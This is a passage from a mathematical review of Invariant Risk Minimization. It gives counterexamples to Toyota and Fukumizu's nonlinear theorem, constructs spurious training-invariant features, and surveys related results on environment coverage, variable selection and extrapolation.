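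As $x_1$ approaches zero, the first component becomes rarer and moves further away, so the density approaches that of $N(0,1)$ at every point and condition (iv) holds. But the mean of $Y$ is $\varepsilon \cdot 1/\varepsilon = 1$ for every $x_1 \ne 0$ and 0 at $x_1 = 0$.

The theorem still holds because the variance of $Y$ in this example is $1/\varepsilon$, which is unbounded as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Every predictor therefore has infinite worst-case risk, and the inclusion is trivially true. The theorem also holds in general. If the variance of $Y$ given $x_1$ is bounded, a continuous density does imply a continuous mean, because a vanishing probability of ever larger values of $Y$ can no longer shift the mean. If the variance is unbounded, all predictors have the same infinite worst-case risk.

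### The classification theorem needs continuity too

The classification theorem has a more serious gap, because it has no continuity condition even though its predictors must be continuous. Toyota and Fukumizu omit its proof, saying it is essentially the same as the first, but the first proof uses continuity twice.

The simplest test has two labels and a single invariant feature. Label 1 has probability 0.9 at every $x_1$ except $x_1 = 0$, where it has probability 0.1. The training environments are all those in which $X_1$ equals 0 with probability zero. Since there are infinitely many, a weighted average of their risks has to replace the sum, with weights chosen so that the pooled distribution of $X_1$ covers the whole real line.

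These environments satisfy (i′). For every $x_1 \neq 0$ they include the two environments from the lemma, so a training-invariant representation cannot depend on $X_2$ there, and by continuity it cannot depend on $X_2$ at $x_1 = 0$ either. Conditions (ii), (iii) and (v) hold as well. The only continuous function that minimises the training risk assigns label 1 a probability of 0.9 everywhere. In the unseen environment where $X_1$ is always 0, its cross-entropy is

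$$-0.1 \ln 0.9 - 0.9 \ln 0.1 \approx 2.08.$$

The true conditional distribution has a cross-entropy of about 0.33 in every environment. The bi-level solution therefore does not have the lowest worst-case risk.

This example disproves the classification theorem with (i′) in place of (i), but not the published theorem, because condition (i) fails here. Label 1 has frequency 0.9 in every training environment, so a constant map is training-invariant, but the label's frequency is 0.1 when $X_1$ is always 0.

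A small change removes this escape. Let the feature space have one dimension, and let label 1 have probability

$$g(x_1) = 0.8 + 0.1\,\frac{x_1}{1 + |x_1|} \quad \text{for } x_1 \neq 0, \qquad g(0) = 0.1.$$

With the same training environments, a training-invariant representation is again a continuous function $\Psi$ of $X_1$. If $\Psi$ took the same value at two different nonzero points, the label probabilities given that value would differ between the environments that fix $X_1$ at each point, because $g$ is strictly increasing away from zero. So $\Psi$ takes a different value at every nonzero point. Because $\Psi$ is continuous, it is then strictly monotone on each side of zero, including at zero, so $\Psi(0)$ also differs from all other values. Knowing $\Psi(X_1)$ is therefore equivalent to knowing $X_1$, and the representation is invariant across all environments.

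Conditions (i), (ii), (iii) and (v) now hold exactly as stated. The bi-level solution matches $g$ away from zero and, by continuity, assigns label 1 a probability of 0.8 at zero. When $X_1$ is always 0, the solution's cross-entropy is about 1.47, whereas the worst-case risk of the true conditional distribution is about 0.61. The published classification theorem is therefore false without a further assumption, at least if it allows infinitely many training environments.

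The conditional probability at a single point has meaning even when $X_1$ is a continuous variable, because the domain set includes environments in which $X_1$ is constant. The published proof of the lemma uses these environments.

If the probability of label 1 jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at $x_1 = 0$ and the training distributions of $X_1$ have positive density around that point, the bi-level problem has no solution, because continuous predictors can come arbitrarily close to the lowest training risk but cannot reach it. The inclusion then holds only because its left side is empty.

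Requiring the probability of each label to be a continuous function of $x_1$ repairs the proof. All three steps then hold, and with finitely many labels, probability cannot escape to infinity. Neither Toyota and Fukumizu's 2023 preprint nor the published version includes this requirement. It is a mild assumption for typical classification problems, since label probabilities seldom change abruptly with the features.

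### The original definition of invariance

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya) characterises IRM by mean invariance. The published regression theorem does not directly cover this condition, but its proof adapts to it with little change.

The lemma still holds under mean invariance. In the numerical case above, the mean of $Y$ given the feature value was 0.798 in one environment and −0.798 in the other. In general, we can let $N$ contain the target values above some threshold, so that the mean of $Y$ is higher within $N$ than outside it. A representation that depends on $X_2$ therefore fails mean invariance as well. The formula in the second step uses only the conditional mean, and the representation in the third step is mean-invariant because it is distribution-invariant.

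So the regression theorem also holds for mean invariance if (i) or (i′) is stated in terms of mean invariance too. Condition (i′) is then harder to satisfy, because more representations can be training-invariant and all of them must ignore $X_2$.

This definition also allows a larger domain set, containing every environment with a given continuous conditional mean of $Y$ given $X_1$, as long as the conditional variance stays below a common limit. The larger set includes the three-variable example. In that example, $2X_1 - X_2$ has mean invariance, so (i′) fails even among linear representations, but the earlier calculation showed that the linear solution is still $X_1$.

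### How the theorem fits with the earlier counterexamples

Kamath and colleagues' 2021 example, in which the bi-level problem selects the wrong one of two invariant predictors, does not contradict the theorem, because their family of environments lacks the pair in the lemma. Every environment in the family belongs to the fixed-conditional domain set for $X_1$, but $X_2$ is also invariant within the family. $X_2$ is not invariant in the full set, where it can equal $-Y$. The losses below are for the two predictors on the family and on the full set.

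| Predictor | Worst-case loss in the family | Worst-case loss in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3\,x_1$ | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| $0.3\,x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.845 |

The loss of $0.3\,x_1$ rises to 0.5 because the full set includes an environment where $X_1$ is always 0, which leaves nothing to predict from. If the training environments all have a negative $\theta$, IRM returns $0.3\,x_2$ for either set because the training data are the same. The theorem applies to neither set, because the family is too small and because in the full set $X_2$ is invariant across the training environments but not across all environments, which violates both (i) and (i′).

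The spurious solutions that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed for cases with too few training environments also violate (i) and (i′), so the theorem excludes them by assumption. Unlike the linear theorems, it gives no number of environments that would be enough to rule them out. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found sufficient conditions for (i) in their setting.

### When a condition fails, or the solution is only approximate

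If one of its conditions fails, the theorem does not bound how far the solution's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu leave estimating this gap to future work.

Under the squared loss, the worst-case risk of the IRM solution can be unbounded when only condition (i) fails. In the earlier example where only the variance of $X_1$ changes between the training environments, IRM returns $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. With Gaussian variables, this representation also has distribution invariance, because the variance of $Y$ given the representation is 0.5 in both environments. Conditions (ii) to (iv) hold as well, in a feature space of any dimension. The conditional mean $X_1$ has a worst-case risk of 1, but the risk of the IRM solution has no upper limit because an unseen environment can fix $X_2$ at any constant.

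Approximate solutions have no guarantee either, even when all the conditions hold. Suppose that $X_1$ is standard normal in every training environment and $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1. A continuous predictor could equal $X_1$ up to $X_1 = 6$ and then rise to $X_1 + 100$ by $X_1 = 7$. Its risk in each training environment would exceed the minimum by less than 0.00001, because $X_1$ exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. In an environment where $X_1$ is always 7, its risk would be 10,001, while the minimum is 1.

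Toyota and Fukumizu also want to extend the result to other sets of environments. They call theirs the simplest for which an invariant representation exists, because the invariant features are some of the input's coordinates. This is unrealistic for images, but the theorem also covers some inputs whose coordinates are not the invariant features. If the observed input is a continuous function of $(X_1, X_2)$ with a continuous inverse, then the continuous functions of the observed input correspond exactly to those of $(X_1, X_2)$, and the theorem applies unchanged. The invariant features can then be complicated functions of all the pixels. The restrictive assumption is that the remaining features may relate to $Y$ in any way.

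### Work since 2024

It is unclear whether anyone has extended or disputed the theorem since its publication. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) approaches unseen environments with different assumptions. It reformulates IRM in terms of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. It treats environments as points in a probability space and assumes, among other things, that an environment affects the risk only through the classifier on top of the representation. To generalise from the training environments to all environments, it also assumes that the training set contains some fundamental environments that form a basis for the rest. This assumption concerns how environments combine, whereas condition (i) compares two sets of representations.

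According to the 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, it is still an open question how to improve the total-variation model's performance in unseen environments. The paper proposes treating the weight of the penalty as a Lagrange multiplier, so that one optimisation minimises the invariant risk while another strengthens the penalty.

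*Clustered Invariant Risk Minimization*, also from 2025, is closer to the linear theorems because it gives the number of training environments needed. Its training environments fall into unknown clusters, with one shared representation and a separate predictor for each cluster. It requires on the order of $d_{\mathrm{sp}} + K^2$ training environments to identify both, where $d_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the dimension of the spurious features and $K$ is the number of clusters.

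## When do invariances found in training hold in unseen environments?

Condition (i) of the 2023 theorem requires every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments to be invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu call its feasibility an "important and unsolved problem shared by all invariance-based methods". For linear representations, the 2019 and 2020 theorems each give a sufficient number of training environments. A neural network can compute far more features than a linear map, and the training environments have to rule out all the spurious ones.

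The set of all environments has to be restricted in some way. Kamath and colleagues point out that one can always add a single unrelated environment to the set. It cannot be detected from the training data, and it can break any relation that held in training.

### Mixtures of the training environments

For one kind of unseen environment, the answer is always yes. Suppose that $\Phi$ has mean invariance across the training environments, and write $m(h)$ for the common mean of $Y$ given $\Phi(X) = h$. Now combine the training distributions $P_e$ with weights $\lambda_e$ that add up to 1. If the feature takes discrete values, the combined distribution satisfies

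$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\mathbf{1}\{\Phi(X)=h\}\big] = \sum_e \lambda_e\, m(h)\, P_e(\Phi(X)=h) = m(h)\,P(\Phi(X)=h),$$

so the mean of $Y$ given the feature is $m(h)$ there too. Some of the weights may be negative, as long as the result is still a probability distribution. The argument also works for distribution invariance, with the probability of any event about $Y$ in place of the mean.

This explains why two environments were enough in the two-bit model. All its joint probabilities are linear in $\beta$, the error rate of the colour, so the distribution at $\beta = 0.9$ is 8 times the one at $\beta = 0.2$ minus 7 times the one at $\beta = 0.1$. A representation that is invariant across the two training environments is therefore also invariant at $\beta = 0.9$ and at every other value of $\beta$.

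The fixed-conditional domain set is much larger than that. When the inputs are continuous, weighted combinations of a finite number of training environments cannot produce all its members.

### More ways to group inputs than equations

A representation sorts the inputs into groups that share a feature value. If the label is binary, invariance across $n$ training environments requires label 1 to be equally frequent within each group in every environment, which gives $n-1$ equations per group. A group can satisfy these equations even if none of its members would alone, because differences between environments can cancel within the group. With four possible inputs, one can check all 15 groupings, but a real-valued input allows uncountably many.

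The following example shows the cancellation at work. Let $Y$ be a fair coin, with values 0 and 1, that is independent of the invariant feature $X_1$. The best prediction from $X_1$ is then a probability of 0.5 for each label, whatever the input. Let $X_1$ be standard normal and independent of $X_2$ and $Y$ in training, and let $X_2$ be uniform on $[0,1]$. Write $t = |X_2 - \tfrac12|$ for the distance of $X_2$ from the middle of the interval. The two training environments are

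$$P(Y = 1 \mid x_2) = 0.1 + 1.6\,t \pm 0.1\,(x_2 - \tfrac12),$$

with the plus sign in one and the minus sign in the other.

The last term keeps $X_2$ as a whole from being training-invariant. But each value of $t$ corresponds to two equally likely inputs, $\tfrac12 - t$ and $\tfrac12 + t$, where the last term has opposite signs, so it cancels when we average over them. Given $t$, label 1 has probability $0.1 + 1.6t$ in both environments, so $t$ is a continuous, training-invariant feature that is entirely spurious.

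The bi-level problem also selects this feature. Pooling the two environments cancels the last term at every input, so $0.1 + 1.6t$ is the best possible prediction on the pooled data. ERM returns this predictor, and so does IRM, because the predictor satisfies the constraint. The table compares it with the correct constant prediction in three environments, all from the fixed-conditional domain set.

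| Environment | Cross-entropy of the constant 0.5 | Cross-entropy of $0.1 + 1.6t$ | Labels that the second predictor gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either training environment | 0.69 | 0.58 | 30% |
| $X_2$ uniform, label 1 has probability $0.9 - 1.6t$ | 0.69 | 1.08 | 70% |
| $X_2 = \tfrac12$ when $Y = 1$, and 0 or 1 when $Y = 0$ | 0.69 | 2.30 | 100% |

The worst-case loss of the IRM solution is thus at least $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, compared with 0.69 for the constant predictor. Only condition (i) fails. The training values of $X_1$ cover the real line, one feature dimension is enough to represent $X_1$, both labels are possible everywhere, and the label probabilities given $X_1$ are continuous, which the classification theorem also needs.

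More environments of this kind would not help either. If we replace the coefficients $\pm 0.1$ with any collection, even an infinite one, of coefficients between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ that average to zero, $t$ remains training-invariant and IRM still returns $0.1 + 1.6t$. To show that $t$ is not invariant beyond the training environments, we would need an environment in which the term $1.6t$ itself changes.

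### The cancellation does not need symmetry

One might suspect that the example works only because it is symmetric around $\tfrac12$. In fact, any two training environments admit such a feature if $X_2$ is a single number with the same continuous distribution in both, independent of $X_1$. We can rescale $X_2$ to be uniform on $[0,1]$. Let $d(x_2)$ be the difference between the two environments in the probability of label 1 given $x_2$, and define

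$$\Phi(x_2) = \int_0^{x_2} d(u)\,du.$$

Label 1 has overall probability 0.5 in both environments, so $d$ averages to zero and $\Phi(0) = \Phi(1) = 0$. For any continuous function $g$ with antiderivative $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}_1[Y g(\Phi)] - \mathbb{E}_2[Y g(\Phi)] = \int_0^1 g(\Phi(x))\,\Phi'(x)\,dx = G(\Phi(1)) - G(\Phi(0)) = 0.$$

The feature has the same distribution in both environments, so the label frequencies given $\Phi$ must agree. In the example above, this construction gives $0.1(t^2 - \tfrac14)$, which carries the same information as $t$. (If the two environments are identical, $\Phi$ is constant, but then $X_2$ itself is training-invariant.) So with two environments of this type, a training-invariant representation is never guaranteed to ignore $X_2$. The harm depends on whether $\Phi$ is informative about $Y$. If it is, the correct constant prediction no longer solves the bi-level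 problem.

A similar result holds for more than two environments if representations may be discontinuous. Suppose $Y$ is still a fair coin independent of $X_1$, and $X_2$ has any density in each of $n$ training environments. For each environment, consider two functions, the density of $X_2$ and the part of that density that belongs to label 1. Suppose these $2n$ functions are linearly independent, as they will be unless the environments are related in some special way. Then there is a set $A$ of values of $X_2$ that has probability 0.5 in every training environment, and the frequency of label 1 within $A$ is the same in all of them, somewhat above 0.5. Whether $X_2$ lies in $A$ is therefore a training-invariant feature that predicts the label.

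The existence of $A$ follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Any set has $2n$ probabilities, namely its probability and its joint probability with label 1 in each environment. By the theorem, the lists of these $2n$ numbers for all possible sets form a convex region. The region is symmetric about the list whose entries are half those of the whole space, since replacing a set by its complement reflects its list through that point. Linear independence means that the region extends in all directions from this centre. Some set $A$ therefore has probability 0.5 in every environment and a joint probability with label 1 that exceeds its value at the centre by the same small amount in every environment.

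The same argument applies to any new environment whose two functions are linearly independent of those from training. One can then choose an $A$ that is informative in every training environment but useless or misleading in the new one. For continuous inputs and unrestricted features, invariance in training therefore guarantees little outside weighted combinations of the training environments. Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem covers only continuous representations, which excludes membership of $A$ because it jumps from 0 to 1. However, a network with a steep enough transition can approximate it as closely as one likes.

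### Families in which two environments are enough

In 2021, Kamath and colleagues obtained a much more favourable answer for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. They describe each environment by a parameter $\theta$ in a set $\Theta$ of real vectors, and ask when the predictors invariant across a set of training values of $\theta$ are exactly those invariant across all of $\Theta$.

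Continuity in $\theta$ does not guarantee that invariances found in training hold in unseen environments. They prove that there is a continuous family with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 in which even training on every environment with $\theta$ below $\tfrac14$ fails to identify the invariances. This can happen in a variant of the two-bit model where the colour's error rate varies throughout, while the digit's error rate is 0.25 for $\theta$ up to $\tfrac14$ and equal to $\theta$ from there on. The family is continuous, and the digit's relation to the label is the same in all of the uncountably many training environments, but it changes once $\theta$ exceeds $\tfrac14$.

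The positive result assumes analyticity instead of continuity, meaning that each probability equals a convergent power series in $\theta$ near every point. An analytic function on a connected set cannot be constant on one stretch and vary elsewhere. If $\Theta$ is open and connected, the family is analytic, and the inputs and labels take finitely many values, then any two training environments, except for a set of pairs with measure zero, are enough to identify all the invariant predictors.

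For any group in a given grouping of the inputs, the difference in the mean of $Y$ between environments $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is an analytic function of the two parameters. This function is either zero everywhere, so the group's mean is invariant across the whole family, or zero only on a set of pairs with measure zero. There are finitely many groupings, and a finite union of sets with measure zero has measure zero. So for almost every pair of environments, every grouping that is not invariant has at least one group in which the mean of $Y$ differs between the two.

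The theorem also covers the fixed-conditional domain set when the inputs take finitely many values. The parameters are the positive probabilities of each $x_1$ and of each $x_2$ given $x_1$ and $y$. Each joint probability is a product of these and the fixed $P^I(y \mid x_1)$, so it is analytic in the parameters. The mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the only predictor that is invariant across the whole set, because some environments in the set concentrate almost all probability on a single input. So for almost any two training environments from the set, the bi-level problem returns this predictor, which has the lowest worst-case risk.

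The argument fails when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because an uncountable union of measure-zero sets can contain every pair of environments. Kamath and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, but it requires the training environments to form a set of positive measure in $\Theta$, so there must be uncountably many. The set $A$ from the previous calculation suggests that the limitation is more than a weakness of the proof.

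Digital images are finite inputs, but this helps little in practice. A black-and-white picture of ten pixels has 1,024 possible values and more than $10^{1900}$ groupings of those values. With two typical environments, no spurious grouping satisfies the equations exactly, but some will come extremely close. In the example with the feature $t$, rounding $X_2$ to a fine symmetric grid and perturbing the label probabilities of one environment by about 0.001 would make $t$ fail the constraint. Detecting a difference of that size would take around two million observations per environment at a single value of $t$.

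### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that nearly invariant representations can fail badly. Their result for nonlinear representations uses the same Gaussian model as their linear theorem, except that the injective function producing the observed input may be nonlinear. In the simplified version of the nonlinear result, the $q$ spurious features $Z_2$ have variance 1 around their mean $Y\nu_e$ in every environment.

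The construction relies on the fact that high-dimensional Gaussian vectors nearly always lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{q}$ from their mean. It places a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon q}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1, around the spurious mean for each label in each training environment, so that together the balls contain almost all the training data. The representation outputs only the invariant features $Z_1$ inside the balls, and both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ outside them. The classifier on top uses the coefficients that ERM would choose. The resulting predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor near the training data and the ERM predictor everywhere else.

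The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-q\,\min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, $p_\epsilon$ is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The penalised form of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty that measures how far the classifier is from optimal in each environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this penalty is at most of the order of $p_\epsilon^2\,(c_\epsilon q + \overline{\lVert\nu\rVert^2})$, where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and the bar denotes the average over the training environments. The penalty is therefore exponentially small in $q$. They also note that distinguishing this predictor from the invariant one would take exponentially many samples, and that the lower risk of ERM outside the balls can make it the preferred solution.

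In a test environment with mean $\nu'$, suppose that $\nu'$ lies at least $(\sqrt\epsilon + \delta)\sqrt q$ away from $\nu_e$ and $-\nu_e$ for every training environment. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a fraction

$$s = \frac{2n}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the test data. With ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, this is about 0.0005. The required distance is 134 if $q = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, but the bound is loose. Computing the Gaussian tail directly shows that $\delta = 0.2$, a distance of 45, already leaves less than one test point in a hundred million inside the balls. That is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations in each spurious feature, which is hardly extreme.

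If the spurious correlations also reverse, the predictor is wrong almost all the time. The theorem assumes that the ERM coefficients work reasonably well in each training environment, and that $\nu'$ is a combination of the training means with a negative sign and a large enough magnitude. Under these assumptions, the average ERM score for each label is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The score is Gaussian, so it has the wrong sign more than 97.5% of the time, and the error rate of the constructed predictor exceeds $0.975 - s$.

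This predictor slightly violates the constraint of the bi-level problem, so an exact solver of that problem would not return this representation. The theorem is therefore about the penalised objective.

Kamath and colleagues object that the environments in the example barely overlap, so the representation can memorise the training environments. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can only have an advantage over ERM when the environments overlap substantially. There is indeed a gap between the training and test environments, but the theorem does not require the training environments to lie far from each other, and the construction works just as well if all the balls coincide. The example with the feature $t$ also shows that overlap alone does not solve the problem. In that example, the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both training environments and in the reversed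 environment, and the constraint holds exactly, yet the IRM solution still gets 70% of the labels wrong.

The intuition behind the linear theorems is that each new environment removes a degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this intuition is "simply wrong" for nonlinear representations. They allow that generalisation is possible if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments, but they expect ERM to do about as well in that case.

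### Selecting variables instead of learning features

If the problem is too many candidate features, an obvious response is to allow fewer. Some methods do this by only choosing which observed variables to use. With $d$ variables, there are $2^d$ subsets, a large but finite number. These methods cannot select a feature such as $t$, because a method that keeps $X_2$ must keep all of it.

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, apply this idea to linear regression. They use the linear model of invariant causal prediction, $Y = \beta^* \cdot X + \varepsilon$ with nonzero coefficients only on an unknown set $S^*$ of variables, but require only that the noise has mean zero given those variables. Other variables may correlate with the noise. Their estimator minimises

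$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta\cdot X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \big(\mathbb{E}_e[(Y - \beta\cdot X)\,X_j]\big)^2.$$

The second term penalises any correlation between the prediction errors and a variable that the predictor uses. Variables with a coefficient of zero incur no penalty, however strongly they correlate with the errors.

The condition on the environments is that if a set of variables has a nonzero correlation with the noise, summed over the environments, then its best linear predictor must differ between at least two environments. Under this condition and with a large enough $\gamma$, the true coefficients $\beta^*$ are the only minimiser. Fan and colleagues describe the condition as minimal for methods that use only linear information. They also show that, among linear predictors, $\beta^*$ has the lowest worst-case risk over all distributions with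 the same conditional mean given the variables in $S^*$, provided that the conditional variance and the mean squares of the inputs stay below a common limit.

An example from the discussion of the linear theorem shows the effect of this restriction. There, IRM could satisfy its constraint by combining three invariant features with a spurious one, $B = k\varepsilon$ plus noise, in training environments with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 3. If a method must choose whole variables instead, the best coefficient of $B$ is $k/(k^2+1)$, whichever of the other features it also uses. This coefficient is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three environments, so any two of them are enough to reject every subset that contains $B$. But $B$ would pass if the only two environments had $k = 2$ and $k = \tfrac12$, because the coefficient is 0.4 in both.

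Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend variable selection to nonlinear regression. They train a network $g$ to predict $Y$, and for each environment an adversary that tries to predict the errors of $g$. The adversary may use only the variables that $g$ uses. With an unrestricted adversary, the penalty on $g$ works out to

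$$\frac12 \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(g(X) - \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_{S_g}]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X_{S_g}$ denotes the variables that $g$ uses. It is zero only if $g$ equals the conditional mean of $Y$ given these variables in every environment.

Gu and colleagues show that efficient estimation is generally possible with only two environments. They attribute this to the exact form of invariance that the penalty enforces and to the restriction on the adversary's variables. One environment can be enough if the user knows more about the true function. For instance, if $g$ must be linear but the adversary may be nonlinear, a nonlinear pattern in the errors can reveal a spurious variable. They also prove that some set of variables always meets their identification condition when the data come from a structural causal model with interventions on the inputs. If the interventions are too limited,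 this set can differ from the direct causes of $Y$, but they argue that it is still useful for prediction in new environments.

Their penalty handles the earlier two-environment example correctly, but only at a high weight. The predictor $0.1 + 1.6t$ depends on $X_2$, so each adversary may use all of $X_2$ and will find the remaining error of $\pm 0.1(x_2 - \tfrac12)$. With the squared loss, this predictor's summed training risk is 0.107 lower than that of the constant 0.5, while its penalty is only 0.00083. The constant therefore has the lower penalised risk only if the weight $\gamma$ is above 128. The weaker the differences between environments, the larger the weight must be, and the more precisely the penalty must be estimated from finite data.

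Like invariant causal prediction, these methods require the invariant features to be among the observed variables, which rules out raw images. Gu and colleagues replace invariant causal prediction's slow search over subsets with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can optimise. These methods solve different optimisation problems over a much smaller class of representations, so their guarantees do not establish condition (i) for the continuous representations in Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem.

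### Recovering the latent variables first

Another way to shrink the set of candidates is to make assumptions about how the data arise that are strong enough to recover the underlying variables from the inputs, and then choose which variables to use. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* for inputs that are an unknown nonlinear, injective function of latent variables, plus noise. They assume that this function is the same in every environment, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the distribution of the latent variables given the label and the environment belongs to a general exponential family. In such a family, the label and the environment affect the density only through $k$ parameters, each of which multiplies a fixed function of the latent variables.

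The diversity requirement is that there are $k+1$ combinations of label and environment for which subtracting the first combination's list of these parameters from each of the other $k$ lists gives linearly independent vectors. If this and some regularity conditions hold, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each.

Each latent variable contributes at least two parameters, so with ten latent variables $k$ is at least 20, and one needs at least 21 combinations of label and environment. A binary label then requires at least 11 environments, while with ten classes three could be enough. Lu and colleagues point out that a single environment may suffice if the target takes enough different values. Like the conditions for linear IRM, the requirement is about linear independence, but variation in the label counts as well as variation between environments.

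Their method then looks for the direct causes of $Y$ among the recovered variables. Two causes of the same effect become more dependent once the effect is known, so the method tests whether each pair of variables becomes more dependent given $Y$. Finally, it trains a predictor on the causes it finds. Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this predictor generalises optimally to all environments that satisfy their assumptions. As with variable selection, the guarantee does not cover solving the bi-level problem directly, and an algorithm that did so on the same data could still choose a spurious feature.

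Their experiments also show how far the practical method is from the theorem. In one regression task, a random neural network turned a cause and an effect of $Y$ into ten observed inputs. The noise in the effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in testing. The mean squared test error was 28 for their method, 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But $Y$ has a variance of 1 in this task, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1.

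## What must the training inputs cover, and how large must the feature space be?

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem requires that the training supports of $X_1$ together cover $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$, and that the feature space have enough dimensions to hold $X_1$. Its classification version also requires every $x_1$ to have at least two possible labels. These conditions are easier to check than condition (i), which compares the representations that are invariant in training with those that are invariant everywhere, but they are not independent of it.

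### Training on [0, 1] and testing at 5

Suppose that $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and that $X_1$ lies between 0 and 1 in every training environment. Any continuous function that equals $x_1$ on $[0,1]$ has the lowest training risk, whatever its values elsewhere. One such function equals $x_1$ everywhere, and another stays at 1 for all $x_1$ above 1. In an unseen environment where $X_1$ is always 5, the mean squared error is 1 for the first function and 17 for the second. Other solutions can have arbitrarily large errors there, so the guarantee fails, because it has to cover every solution.

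Requiring the functions to be smooth does not help, because smooth functions can also agree on an interval and differ outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes regularity as local and extrapolation as global. Smoothness or sparsity can make a function learnable within the training range without determining its values outside that range.

The representation is also unconstrained outside the training range. Let $b$ be a continuous function that is zero on $[0,1]$ and positive above 1, and take $\Phi = x_1 + b(x_1)\,x_2$. In training this equals $x_1$, so it is training-invariant. At $x_1 = 5$ it depends on the spurious feature $x_2$, so by Toyota and Fukumizu's lemma it is not invariant across all environments. Condition (i) therefore fails along with condition (ii). The same construction works whenever finitely many training environments leave some region of $X_1$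 uncovered and the feature space is large enough to hold $X_1$. So with finitely many training environments, condition (ii) follows from the other conditions.

Condition (i) requires at least two environments to cover each region. Suppose that $X_1$ is a patient's age, and that one hospital treats only children and the other only adults. Together they cover all ages, but the full input never takes the same value in both hospitals. The full input, including its spurious features, is therefore trivially training-invariant, as with the X-ray images that carry a hospital's logo. More generally, if only one training environment reaches some region of $X_1$, a continuous representation can use $X_2$ within that region and remain training-invariant.

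### Gaussian and bounded inputs

A Gaussian variable has positive density everywhere, so one environment with Gaussian $X_1$ is enough for condition (ii), as long as no combination of its coordinates is constant. Two such environments cover every region twice. But a standard normal variable exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so most data sets would contain no example above 5.

Ages, test scores and pixel intensities are bounded, so their values can't cover $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$. The proof still works if a closed set $K$ replaces $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$, as long as $X_1$ stays in $K$ in every environment and the training supports cover $K$. If age is the only invariant feature and the training patients' ages cover the range from 20 to 80, the guarantee can hold for any hospital whose patients are all in that range, even if most of them are 75.

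If there are several invariant features, the training data must cover their combinations. A data set might include every age and every dose of a drug but no old patients on high doses, which leaves the predictor undetermined for those patients. Ten features divided into ten intervals each have $10^{10}$ combinations, so coverage is hard to achieve even when $X_1$ is much less complex than the shape of an animal.

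### What a linear model buys

If the conditional mean is linear and the predictor must be too, the training values only need to determine the coefficients. In the example above, data on $[0,1]$ fix the slope of the line, and so the prediction at 5. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the linear theorem of 2019. The theorem's condition on the environments involves only averages of products, such as $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$. Variables that are uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ have variance 1, and linear combinations of them can have any covariance matrix. Bounded training data can therefore satisfy the condition, even though unseen environments may lie arbitrarily far away. The 2021 paper also states that with enough such training environments the solution has the lowest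 worst-case risk, which the 2019 paper left implicit.

Extrapolation along a line magnifies errors, though. If we fit a line with an intercept to $n$ observations with $x_1$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and noise of variance 1, the variance of the prediction is about $1/n$ at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $244/n$ at $x_1 = 5$. The true relationship may also be nonlinear in a way that is hard to detect in the training data. If the true mean is $x_1^2$, the best line on $[0,1]$ is $x_1 - 1/6$, which adds only 0.006 to the mean squared error in training, but at $x_1 = 5$ it predicts 4.8 when the true mean is 25.

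Some classes of functions much larger than the linear ones still allow extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives rates of convergence outside the training support for holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point of their domain. The rates depend on how regular the function is and on the support of the test distribution. The estimators need an estimate of that support in advance, and unbounded supports are considerably harder. Extrapolating far from the training support is difficult because a function can be small there and large elsewhere. For example, a polynomial of degree 5 can stay between $-0.001$ and $0.001$ throughout $[0,1]$ and still reach 930 at 5.

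### Linear classification without overlap

For classification, linearity buys much less. Ahuja and colleagues consider hidden invariant features $Z_1$, with at least two coordinates, and hidden spurious features $Z_2$. The observed input is an invertible linear mixture of them. The label is

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma \cdot Z_1 \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

except that a random flip reverses it with probability $q < \tfrac12$. The flips are independent of both groups of features, so $Z_2$ adds nothing to what $Z_1$ reveals about the label. Ahuja and colleagues then call the invariant features fully informative. They consider this typical of data that people label, since someone who labels a digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour.

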